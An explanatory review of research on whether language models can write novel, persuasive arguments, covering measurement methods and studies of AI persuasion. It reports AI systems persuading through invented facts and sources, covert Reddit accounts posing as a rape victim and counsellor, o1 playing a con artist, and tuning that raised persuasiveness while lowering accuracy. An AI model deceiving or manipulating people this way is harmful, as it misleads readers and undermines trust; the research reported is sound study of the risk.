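# Whether and When Language Models Can Generate Novel, Persuasive Arguments

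## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. People use these programs to write essays, speeches and replies in debates, and much of this text consists of arguments. The question is whether a language model can write an argument that is both new and able to change minds, and when one will if none does already. These two properties have little to do with each other.

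"Persuasive" describes an argument's effect on its readers, and "novel" describes its relation to other arguments. To find out whether an essay persuades, a researcher needs readers but doesn't need to know where the essay came from. Readers are not much help in judging whether it is new, because an argument that seems fresh to a thousand of them may have appeared in a pamphlet from 1890, so the researcher has to check the earlier literature.

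Even good evidence on novelty and persuasiveness, if gathered separately, doesn't show how often a model's arguments are both novel and persuasive. Suppose half of a model's arguments are persuasive and one in ten is novel. The share that is both could be anywhere from zero to one in ten, so finding it requires measuring both properties in the same texts.

### Argument, soundness, persuasion, novelty, coherence

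An argument is a claim together with reasons offered for accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) calls the reasons premises and the claim a conclusion, and reserves "argumentation" for the activity of exchanging reasons. The distinction matters because experiments can test either one. Participants who read a single message are responding to a finished argument, while a conversation in which the persuader can answer objections tests argumentation.

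Everyday arguments often leave premises unstated. For example, "The forecast says heavy rain, so take an umbrella" relies on the premise that you would rather stay dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes the usual remedy, which is to write out the premises and conclusion, including any unstated ones, before judging the argument. This also helps in judging novelty, since two essays without a sentence in common may contain the same argument.

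The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the strict definition of soundness. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and it is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. Hardly any policy arguments meet this definition, because they go from patchy evidence to a probable effect, and then to a recommendation that depends on a value judgement nobody can simply look up. For such arguments, many informal logicians use a looser standard from Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, who ask for premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. This is about the most one can demand of a newspaper column, and careful people will sometimes disagree about whether a given column meets it.

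The persuasive effect of an argument is the change of opinion it causes, measured against people who did not receive it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this effect depends on the topic, how entrenched the reader's belief is and how much the reader trusts the speaker, so a figure for persuasiveness applies only to a particular combination of text, audience and issue. Flattery or a confident tone may also change people's minds, so a measured change of opinion does not by itself show whether the argument's reasons caused it.

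Bad arguments can persuade too. A fallacy is an argument that looks legitimate but isn't, and one explanation of why fallacies succeed is that most of them closely resemble legitimate arguments. For example, an attack on a speaker's character is usually irrelevant, but it is fair when the speaker is a witness asking a court to take his word. Readers often don't work out which kind of argument they are reading.

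An argument is novel if nobody has made it before. People also call an argument new when it is only new to them, and the two senses need different tests. Coherence is how well a reply fits everything said before it, including the speaker's own earlier statements, so a speaker who sticks to a false story is still coherent. Raters look for several kinds of coherence.

A text can have any one of these four properties without the other three. Four imagined replies, from different conversations about whether a city should make its buses free, show this. The facts about readers and earlier writings are assumed for the sake of illustration.

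Suppose a language model replies, "Free buses cost the city nothing. Every town that tried them emptied its roads within a month, and the small tax that pays for them is money well spent," and readers become much more favourable to free buses. The reply is persuasive, but its claim about every town is false, campaigners have used these lines for decades, and it contradicts itself by saying that the buses cost nothing and that a tax pays for them.

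One novel reply is "Fares should go because coins hold the moods of the people who carried them, and drivers who handle coins all day grow sad. Drivers never touch the money anyway." No one has written this before, but it persuades nobody. Its main premise is absurd, and its second sentence contradicts its first.

A reply can be sound without being novel, persuasive or coherent. Suppose the question is whether night buses are safe, and a writer who has spent the last ten minutes insisting that the city collects no fares replies, "The city collects nine million a year in fares. If it stops charging, it will no longer collect them. So free buses would cost it nine million a year in fares." If the figure is correct, the argument is sound. It isn't novel, because any treasurer would open with it, and it doesn't persuade readers who already know it. It is incoherent because it doesn't address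 the question and contradicts what the writer said earlier.

If someone asks who would pay, a coherent reply could be "Nobody would have to, since, as I said, a bus costs nothing to run once the city has bought it." This answers the question and agrees with what the writer said before. But the premise is false, the mistake is an old one, and the reply doesn't change any reader's mind.

### What a language model does

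*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the standard account of how these systems work. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token, P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). After "To be or not to", it might give "be" the highest probability. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The program usually picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same request can produce a good argument one time and a poor one the next.

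Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of websites, books, articles and code. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In the second, post-training, developers train the model on examples of requests with suitable responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours the kind of answer people rank highly. They also train many recent models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Because post-training shapes how a model argues, two models pretrained on the same text may argue quite differently.

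The prompt is the text a user or researcher gives the model. It may be one line ("write an argument for free buses") or include facts about the reader, advice on rhetoric and sample essays. Experiments that use the same model with different prompts therefore test, to some extent, different persuaders. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at once, including the prompt and the conversation so far. Text outside the window cannot influence the reply, which limits coherence in very long conversations. Even text inside the window may have no influence.

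Language models are trained to predict text, but it does not follow that they can only repeat what they have read. Millière and Buckner call the mistake of drawing that kind of conclusion the redescription fallacy. It treats the objective used to train a system as a full account of what the system does, and it ignores post-training. The opposite mistake is to accept impressive output as evidence of novelty, because results on persuasion or coherence cannot replace a test of novelty. Millière and Buckner recall a thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that converses by looking up each remark in a giant database of stored exchanges and giving the matching reply. They do not think that language models literally work this way. But Block's machine would be coherent for as long as anyone talked to it, and if its database held persuasive speeches, it would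 be persuasive without ever producing a new sentence.

Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model to score arguments. This model judge reads one text, or two side by side, and returns a score or a preference. Its rating at best predicts whether people would change their opinions. How much to trust it depends on whether anyone has compared the model's judgments with people's judgments of the same texts. Judging novelty is harder still, because the model must also recall or find the earlier work that would show an argument to be old.

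### How to read a persuasion experiment

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people to find out whether an essay arguing for free buses changes opinions. They use random assignment, which means that chance decides which 1,000 people read the essay and which 1,000 do not. The two groups then differ at the outset only by luck, and in large groups those differences mostly even out. If people chose for themselves, those who already liked buses might choose to read the essay, and the researchers would mistake their enthusiasm for its effect.

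The people who do not read the essay form the control group. They show what opinions would have been without the essay, given that week's news and the effects of answering a survey. In some studies the control group does nothing. In others it gets an active control, which is a similar task without the persuasion, such as reading or chatting about a neutral topic. Reading or chatting alone then cannot explain any difference between the groups.

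Everyone then rates their support for free buses from 0 to 100. If the readers average 58 and the control group averages 52, the effect is 6 percentage points. A rise in the share of people in favour from 40% to 46% is also 6 percentage points, although the number of supporters grows by 15%. An average effect of 6 points could come from everybody moving a little, or from one reader in ten moving by 60 while the rest stayed put.

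Another 2,000 people would give a slightly different estimate, and the 95% confidence interval indicates how much estimates vary between samples. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. Suppose the ratings in each group have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 25 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000), or about 1.1 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 3.8 to 8.2. With only 100 people in each group, it would run from about −0.9 to 12.9. That range includes zero, so the smaller experiment could not rule out that the essay had no effect. Readers of such studies often forget that it could not rule out a large effect either.

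Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses, sample size and method of analysis before they collect the data. Otherwise they could measure ten outcomes, find one that changed and present it as the one they had planned to test. They can still ask a poor question or recruit unrepresentative participants.

All these methods test persuasiveness. Random assignment can show that an argument changed readers' minds, but it cannot show that nobody had thought of the argument before, however many readers take part.

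### Three readings of "can"

The claim that a language model can write a novel, persuasive argument may mean that a model has done so once, with a person picking the result out of many attempts. It may also mean that a model does so on request, or that it does so reliably without anyone choosing among its outputs, editing them or coaching it.

Researchers who test models on tasks with checkable answers use measures that roughly match these readings. One of them, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. With k = 1, it reflects what a user would get from a single query (*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, 2026). *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests models on auditing work, also uses pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

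If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the probability that all k succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. A model that writes a good argument one time in ten has about an 88% chance of producing at least one in twenty attempts. A person who reads all twenty and keeps the best will therefore probably have a good argument, while a user who asks once usually won't. A model that succeeds nine times in ten has only about a 35% chance of succeeding on all ten of ten attempts.

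These figures depend on being able to recognise a success. A program can check an arithmetic answer, but picking out the one new and convincing argument from twenty drafts takes expertise, and the person who does it may deserve part of the credit. A large k also makes it more likely that flawed reasoning will produce a correct answer at least once.

To estimate pass@k from N recorded attempts with C successes, researchers use 1 − (N−C choose k)/(N choose k), where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of N. One success in ten attempts gives an estimate of 50% for k = 5. With no successes, the estimate is zero for every k, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the true probability need not be zero. Asking a chatbot for a new argument ten times and getting ten old ones therefore shows little more than that new ones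 are not common.

"When" therefore has a different answer for each reading. If selection is allowed, one well-documented case is enough to set the date. The on-request reading needs a fair sample of requests with the failures counted. The reliable reading needs long runs without help, which no model could manage before it had succeeded once. The gap between the dates could be months or many years, and a high pass@k does not show which, because it measures repeated attempts by the current model and neither predicts nor limits what further training would achieve. A forecast that gives a year is incomplete unless it also states which reading the year is for.

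## Measuring persuasion as a change of opinion

To measure how far an argument changes opinions, researchers usually ask people how much they agree with a claim, show them the argument and ask again. They also put the question twice to a control group. The persuasive effect is the readers' average change minus the control group's:

effect = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before)

Here T is the average agreement of the people who read the argument (the treated group), and C is the average agreement of the control group. Suppose the claim is that a city should make its buses free. If the treated group's average rises from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale and the control group's rises from 50 to 51, the effect is (60 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 9 points. The control group's one-point rise might come from people thinking harder about buses the second time someone asks.

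Asking people for a rating before the argument as well as after it makes the estimate of persuasion more precise. With random assignment, a researcher could skip the first question and compare only the final ratings, but people differ from one another much more than they change in ten minutes, and subtracting each person's first rating removes most of that variation. If the ratings have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between people's first and second ratings is ρ (1 would be a perfect match), the changes have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ = 25 and ρ = 0.8, that is 15.8. In an experiment with 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups' averages then falls from 1.1 points to 0.7, the same reduction as recruiting two and a half times as many people.

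Asking for people's opinions before they read the essay can also distort the measured effect. Someone who has just answered 50 may stay near 50 to look consistent, which shrinks the effect. Someone else may notice the repeated question, guess that the essay was meant to change their answer, and change it to comply, which inflates the effect.

### What can distort the figure

A person who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument, which is called a ceiling effect. Suppose an essay would raise anyone's agreement by 10 points if the scale had room, but half its readers start at 50 and half at 98. The measured average increase is 6 points. Researchers can avoid this by arguing against what each participant already thinks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* may contain an example of a ceiling effect. In that experiment, 1,968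 people talked with GPT-4, which had instructions to strengthen their political views, weaken them or chat about something non-political. GPT-4 weakened views but did not strengthen them. People with firm opinions have little room to become firmer, although it may also be easier to create doubt than to remove it.

The measured change in opinion depends on the choice of issue as much as on the scale. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on election experiments in which a chatbot moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. Using many issues makes the average less dependent on any one of them. In *DeliberationBench*, for example, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals.

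Demand effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by their guesses about what the researcher wants to hear, are harder to remove. The control group cancels them only if its members feel the same pressure as the treatment group. People who have just chatted about gardening have no reason to think that anyone wants them to like free buses, so an active control can leave the demand effect in place.

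Persuasive effects also fade. David Rand, a senior author on the election studies, told AFP that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. He added that social scientists rarely find any effect a month later. Following up also gives some protection against demand effects, since participants' wish to please the researcher probably doesn't last a month.

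### Anthropic's single-message study

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* in April 2024. The paper is a clear early example of the single-message design. The researchers chose 28 topics, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration, on which they expected few people to have settled views. They wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each topic, 56 in all. For each claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, knowing that the most persuasive author would earn a bonus.

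Five Claude models from three generations wrote arguments of the same length in response to four prompts. The first prompt asked for a case that would win over a sceptic, the second told the model to play an expert persuasive writer, and the third asked for logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the model to make up facts and sources.

The study had 3,832 participants. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it and rated their support again. Three people did this for each argument. The researchers averaged the three changes in rating, then averaged the results for all arguments from the same source, pooling the four prompts.

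Each new generation scored higher than the one before, among both small and large models. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, came closest to the human writers, who scored highest. The difference was not statistically significant, so Opus may have matched the human writers or trailed them modestly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) later pooled many such comparisons and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. Averaging over prompts also hides how persuasive a model can be with the best prompt, which in Anthropic's study was the one that allowed it to make things up.

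As a control, participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their opinions barely moved. This shows that they were not clicking at random. It does little to rule out demand effects, because a participant who would move from 4 to 5 on space ethics out of politeness is unlikely to do the same on the freezing point of water. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that some people may have reported larger changes because they thought the study called for them. They also suspect that participants anchored on their first ratings, since most moved up one point or not at all.

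They list other limits too. Readers saw one message and could not object to it, and the human writers were not experts in persuasion. The participants spoke English, and both they and the topics were largely American. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted or affected what people did.

Three readers are also too few to judge a single argument. If individual changes have a standard deviation of one point, the average of three has a standard error of about 0.6, which is large when most people move by one point or not at all. The averages for whole models are much steadier, but identifying an argument that is both novel and persuasive requires a reliable figure for that argument, and therefore many more readers for each text.

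Recent experiments are larger. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. Model size alone may not explain such differences. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%, and both are likely to matter more than making models bigger.

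### Ratings and preferences

Asking readers how persuasive a text seems is easier than measuring whether it changes their minds. Much of the research on language models takes this easier approach, as Dönmez and Falenska note in *I understand your perspective* (2025). *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), which studies replies to vaccine-sceptical posts, uses a typical scale of eight 7-point items. Four concern the message's impact, such as whether it is convincing, and four concern qualities such as being logical or true to life.

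Answers to the eight items were highly consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of this consistency, with a maximum of 1) of 0.91. This suggests that the items measure a common impression, but not that the impression predicts a change of opinion. The scale also had a ceiling problem, because the average score of 6 out of 7 left little room for higher scores.

People's impressions can change without a matching change in their behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about giving to charity. People's trust and empathy changed, but their donations did not consistently change with them. Ratings may also depend on more than the text. Dönmez and Falenska cite a 2023 study by Elise Karinshak and colleagues in which readers often found machine-written messages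 in favour of vaccination more persuasive than human ones, except when the messages were labelled as machine-written.

A pairwise preference test asks people to choose between two texts, which avoids the problem that some raters are stricter than others. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a report on the model's safety tests, includes one. People saw two short political messages that different models had written from the same prompt for the same side, and picked the more persuasive. A version of o1 without safety measures won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. This result gives some evidence of how the two models rank, but it doesn't measure how far either could change people's opinions, because one message wins each comparison even if neither changes anyone's mind.

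OpenAI also used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their view marks the reply responsible with a delta (Δ). OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies to them, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators rated the replies for persuasiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The o1 models and GPT-4o scored at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile.

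The percentile here is the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. It compares replies rather than people, so a score of 85% does not mean that o1 argues better than 85% of the forum's users. The evaluation also did not measure changes of opinion, because the evaluators were judging arguments against other people's views, and the people who held those views never saw the models' replies. OpenAI describes the task as devising "an effective rebuttal or novel argument", but its procedure has no step for checking whether an argument is new.

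In two further tests at OpenAI, the target of the persuasion was a model. In one, o1 played a con artist and persuaded GPT-4o to pay in 27% of 1,000 simulated conversations. That result does not show how easily people would be persuaded.

### Model judges

Model judges are cheaper still, but tests of them from 2024 gave mixed results. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used a collection of debates with recorded votes and found that models were about as good as people at telling strong arguments from weak ones, and that several models combined were better. In *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal and colleagues, 2024), one model argued about climate change with another that played a sceptic. The sceptic and human judges agreed on which kinds of argument worked best, including those that offered facts or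 expressed support.

Anthropic, however, had models take its before-and-after test in place of people, and found that the models' scores did not correlate well with human scores. Its researchers suspected that models favour their own writing, or agree too readily with whatever they read. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can agree with a vote or a judge's impression without predicting how much an argument changes people's opinions.

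*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) reports a larger test, which used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/changemyview. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models read each reply separately and judged whether it would change the poster's view.

The researchers scored the models with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance: κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share expected by chance. Half of the replies had earned deltas, so p_e is 0.5 and κ is 2p_o − 1. The values ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which means the models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

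The wording of the task strongly affected the models' judgments. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the poster, but when it read the same replies as an outside observer, it predicted that the poster would accept about 20%. The models also agreed with one another much more than with the human posters, so averaging several models' judgments would not remove their shared mistakes.

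One of those mistakes matters for the search for new arguments. Posters were more likely to give a delta to a reply whose vocabulary differed from that of their own post, while the models were less likely to accept such a reply (odds ratios 1.15 and 0.91, where 1 means no association). A judge with this bias may mark an argument down for introducing new material. However, the measure only counts words shared by the post and the reply, so an old argument would also count as different if its wording differed from the post's.

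These low scores may understate how well models can predict persuasion. A delta records one person's reaction on one day, which a human stranger would also find hard to predict. It also reduces every degree of persuasion to a yes or no. A model that predicted the average change of opinion among a thousand readers quite well could still score badly on this test.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

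From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among people already arguing on r/changemyview by posting machine-written replies without telling anyone. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they filtered out posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses of the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's history. In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, which users award to comments that change their view.

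The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a model judge picked one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content before it was posted. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, and the team excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time (95% confidence interval 13% to 25%), generic ones 17% (12% to 23%) and community-aligned ones 9% (5% to 14%). The human baseline was 3%.

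The team randomly assigned posts to the three conditions, so comparisons among them are the best supported. Personal information made little visible difference, and training on past winners seems to have made replies less persuasive. The comparison with humans is weaker because posts were not randomly assigned to human or machine replies. The human baseline includes direct replies from all users, including careless ones, whereas each machine reply had won a tournament among 16 drafts. The team also ranked its accounts against individual users, and placed the personalised condition in the 98th percentile even among experienced ones. But those users chose which posts to answer and did not have a tournament to select their best drafts.

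Another concern is that 55% of the posts were deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, about 70 of the remaining posts produced a delta. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced one, the overall rate would be about 6.6%, so deletions alone probably do not explain the gap. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program* also criticises the team for not controlling for bots, trolls or how the forum's delta system works.

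In some replies, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A poster who changes their mind after reading a survivor's testimony may be responding to the survivor rather than to the reasons given. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* examines how the comments used identity and claims of authority.

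A delta also doesn't measure a change of opinion on a scale. In one human exchange reproduced in the abstract, the poster awards a delta and thanks the writer for raising "factors that I previously ignored". An old argument can prompt the same thanks if it is new to that reader.

The posters had not consented to the experiment. The researchers said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and its importance justified breaking the forum's rule against machine-written comments. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow Reddit's rules, but NBC Miami reported that this advice was not binding. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, they said the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had managed to study the forum with a downloaded copy of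 its data. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

The results survive only in an abstract, which the team wrote while the experiment was still running and which never became a peer-reviewed paper. The abstract is some evidence that selected machine replies, some with invented biographies, earned deltas more often than the forum's ordinary comments. It is too weak to support the team's claim of "surpassing all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness".

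A later field experiment had the control group that the Zurich team lacked. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

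Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, those effects are about 0.9 and 9 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument about politics. People who rarely raised the topic would have read few of the arguments, so the small effect doesn't show that the arguments were weak. Demand effects may explain part of the larger change, because everyone in the open conversation knew its purpose.

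## What makes machine-written arguments change opinions

An openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by about nine points in Kalla's experiment, but the result doesn't show why. The cause could be the model's size, training or instructions, the information it has about the reader, the back-and-forth, or the number of facts it offers. The largest attempt to separate these causes is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025.

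The researchers report running three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. Conversations had to last at least two turns and could last up to ten, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

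The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and the largest were GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. In the average condition, the conversation moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points.

### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured model size by the computation used in pretraining. Each tenfold increase was associated with a 1.59-point gain in persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). If the trend held, a model with a hundred times the computation of the largest 2025 models would be about 3.2 points more persuasive than they were.

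Developers post-train their models in different and mostly secret ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. The researchers therefore gave a set of openly available models identical post-training, and among these a tenfold increase in size raised persuasiveness by 1.83 points. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimate was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so size may have made no difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

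An earlier study by the same group, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), used 720 messages that 24 models wrote about ten American policy issues. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 adults to read a message from a model, a message from a human researcher or nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 points, and the effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count. Doubling a model's size therefore added about 0.9 points (1.26 × ln 2), whether from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion or from 100 billion to 200 billion.

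Even that may overstate how much size helps. A curve that flattens sooner fitted the data somewhat better, and it implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. The researchers had not preregistered this curve, and the projection goes far beyond the sizes they tested. But the flattening also appears among the models they did test. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

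To explain the pattern, the researchers scored each message for length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral and emotional language. None of these predicted how persuasive a model was, but a score for whether the text was legible, on topic and in favour of the assigned side did. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 were not persuasive, and the best models already scored 3. Much of the advantage of larger models may therefore come from writing a coherent paragraph for the assigned side, which small models can fail to do.

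### Training and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two post-training methods to make models more persuasive. One was to train models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.26 points, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The second method used a reward model, a model that scores another model's replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. Among the open models, this increased opinion change by 2.32 points. Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People who can't afford a leading model could therefore build a persuasive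 one.

The reward model helped less with models that their developers had already post-trained, with an average gain of 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts vary less, so there is less to choose from. Because a reward model is trained on past conversations, it might also undervalue arguments unlike any in them, though the experiments did not test this.

Instructions mattered about as much. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The plainest told it to be as persuasive as it could, and another told it to provide facts and evidence. Others asked it to tell stories, show that other people agreed, appeal to the participant's moral values, argue in the style of a British parliamentary debate, or draw out the participant's views before arguing (deep canvassing). The last described all these strategies and let the model choose.

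The prompt to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for the plain prompt, which only asked for persuasion. The next best prompt beat the plain one by only 1.37 points, and the prompts for moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain one. Perhaps a seven-turn chat is too short to spend the first few turns listening.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments, where the models relied more on relevant facts and evidence than on sophisticated psychological techniques. But the prompts had told the models to argue respectfully and with evidence, so this is weaker support than it appears. The *Levers* experiments are a better test because they assigned prompts at random.

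### Personal information

Personalisation, which many people worry could let a model find the argument best suited to each voter, added 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64) in the British experiments, and no method added more than one point. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written explanation. For others, the researchers used personal data, including age, gender, education, party and ideology, to train the model or to help the reward model choose replies.

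Earlier work on single messages had similar results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) added participants' personal data to GPT-4's prompts during the survey. The tailored messages persuaded people, but were not statistically significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Personal data played a larger role in a debate experiment with GPT-4.

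These results concern information the model has before the conversation starts. In any conversation, tailored or not, a participant can say "I'd support free buses if I thought anyone would use them", and the model can reply to that. The small effect of personal data therefore doesn't show that fitting an argument to the person is useless. Knowing a participant's objection may help the model persuade them more than knowing their age and party.

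### Conversation and the number of facts

In the *Levers* experiments, conversations persuaded more than single messages, as they should if replying to objections helps. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word message from the same model, an increase of 41%. For GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 points, or 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

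By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two smaller studies that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The larger British samples give more precise estimates, so the advantage of conversation is probably real, at least for nine-minute conversations with recent models. But nine minutes of chat contain far more material than 200 words, so participants may have changed their minds either because the model answered them or because it gave them more information.

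To measure how much information the models gave people, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769. Prompts that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.76, though with only eight prompts the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. The researchers estimate that the number of claims per conversation accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across their conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

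The experiment randomized the prompt each model received, but not the number of claims it made. An instruction to give evidence could also make replies longer, more specific or more confident, and any of these changes might be what persuades people. In the same paper, the reward model increased the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have added about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. The reward model was probably choosing replies that were also better in some other way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) uses a speed-limited model to examine claim density further.

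A rival explanation is that models win people over by being agreeable. *I understand your perspective* compared replies from three older models with human replies that had earned deltas on r/changemyview, which are awarded for changing someone's view. Nearly all the machine replies expressed trust in the poster, often in the words of the paper's title. Crowdworkers thought the machine's reply more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases, but they were guessing about someone else's opinion. Human replies that had earned deltas seldom expressed trust, but they conveyed knowledge, or similarity to the poster, more often than human replies that had not.

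### How accurate the facts were

A model that makes 25 claims in nine minutes may get many of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate every claim for accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted scores above 50 as accurate, and 81% of claims met that threshold. Two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 of the messages, and their ratings correlated with the rating model's at 0.84. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this check is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable for other models' claims.

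The settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.22 points.

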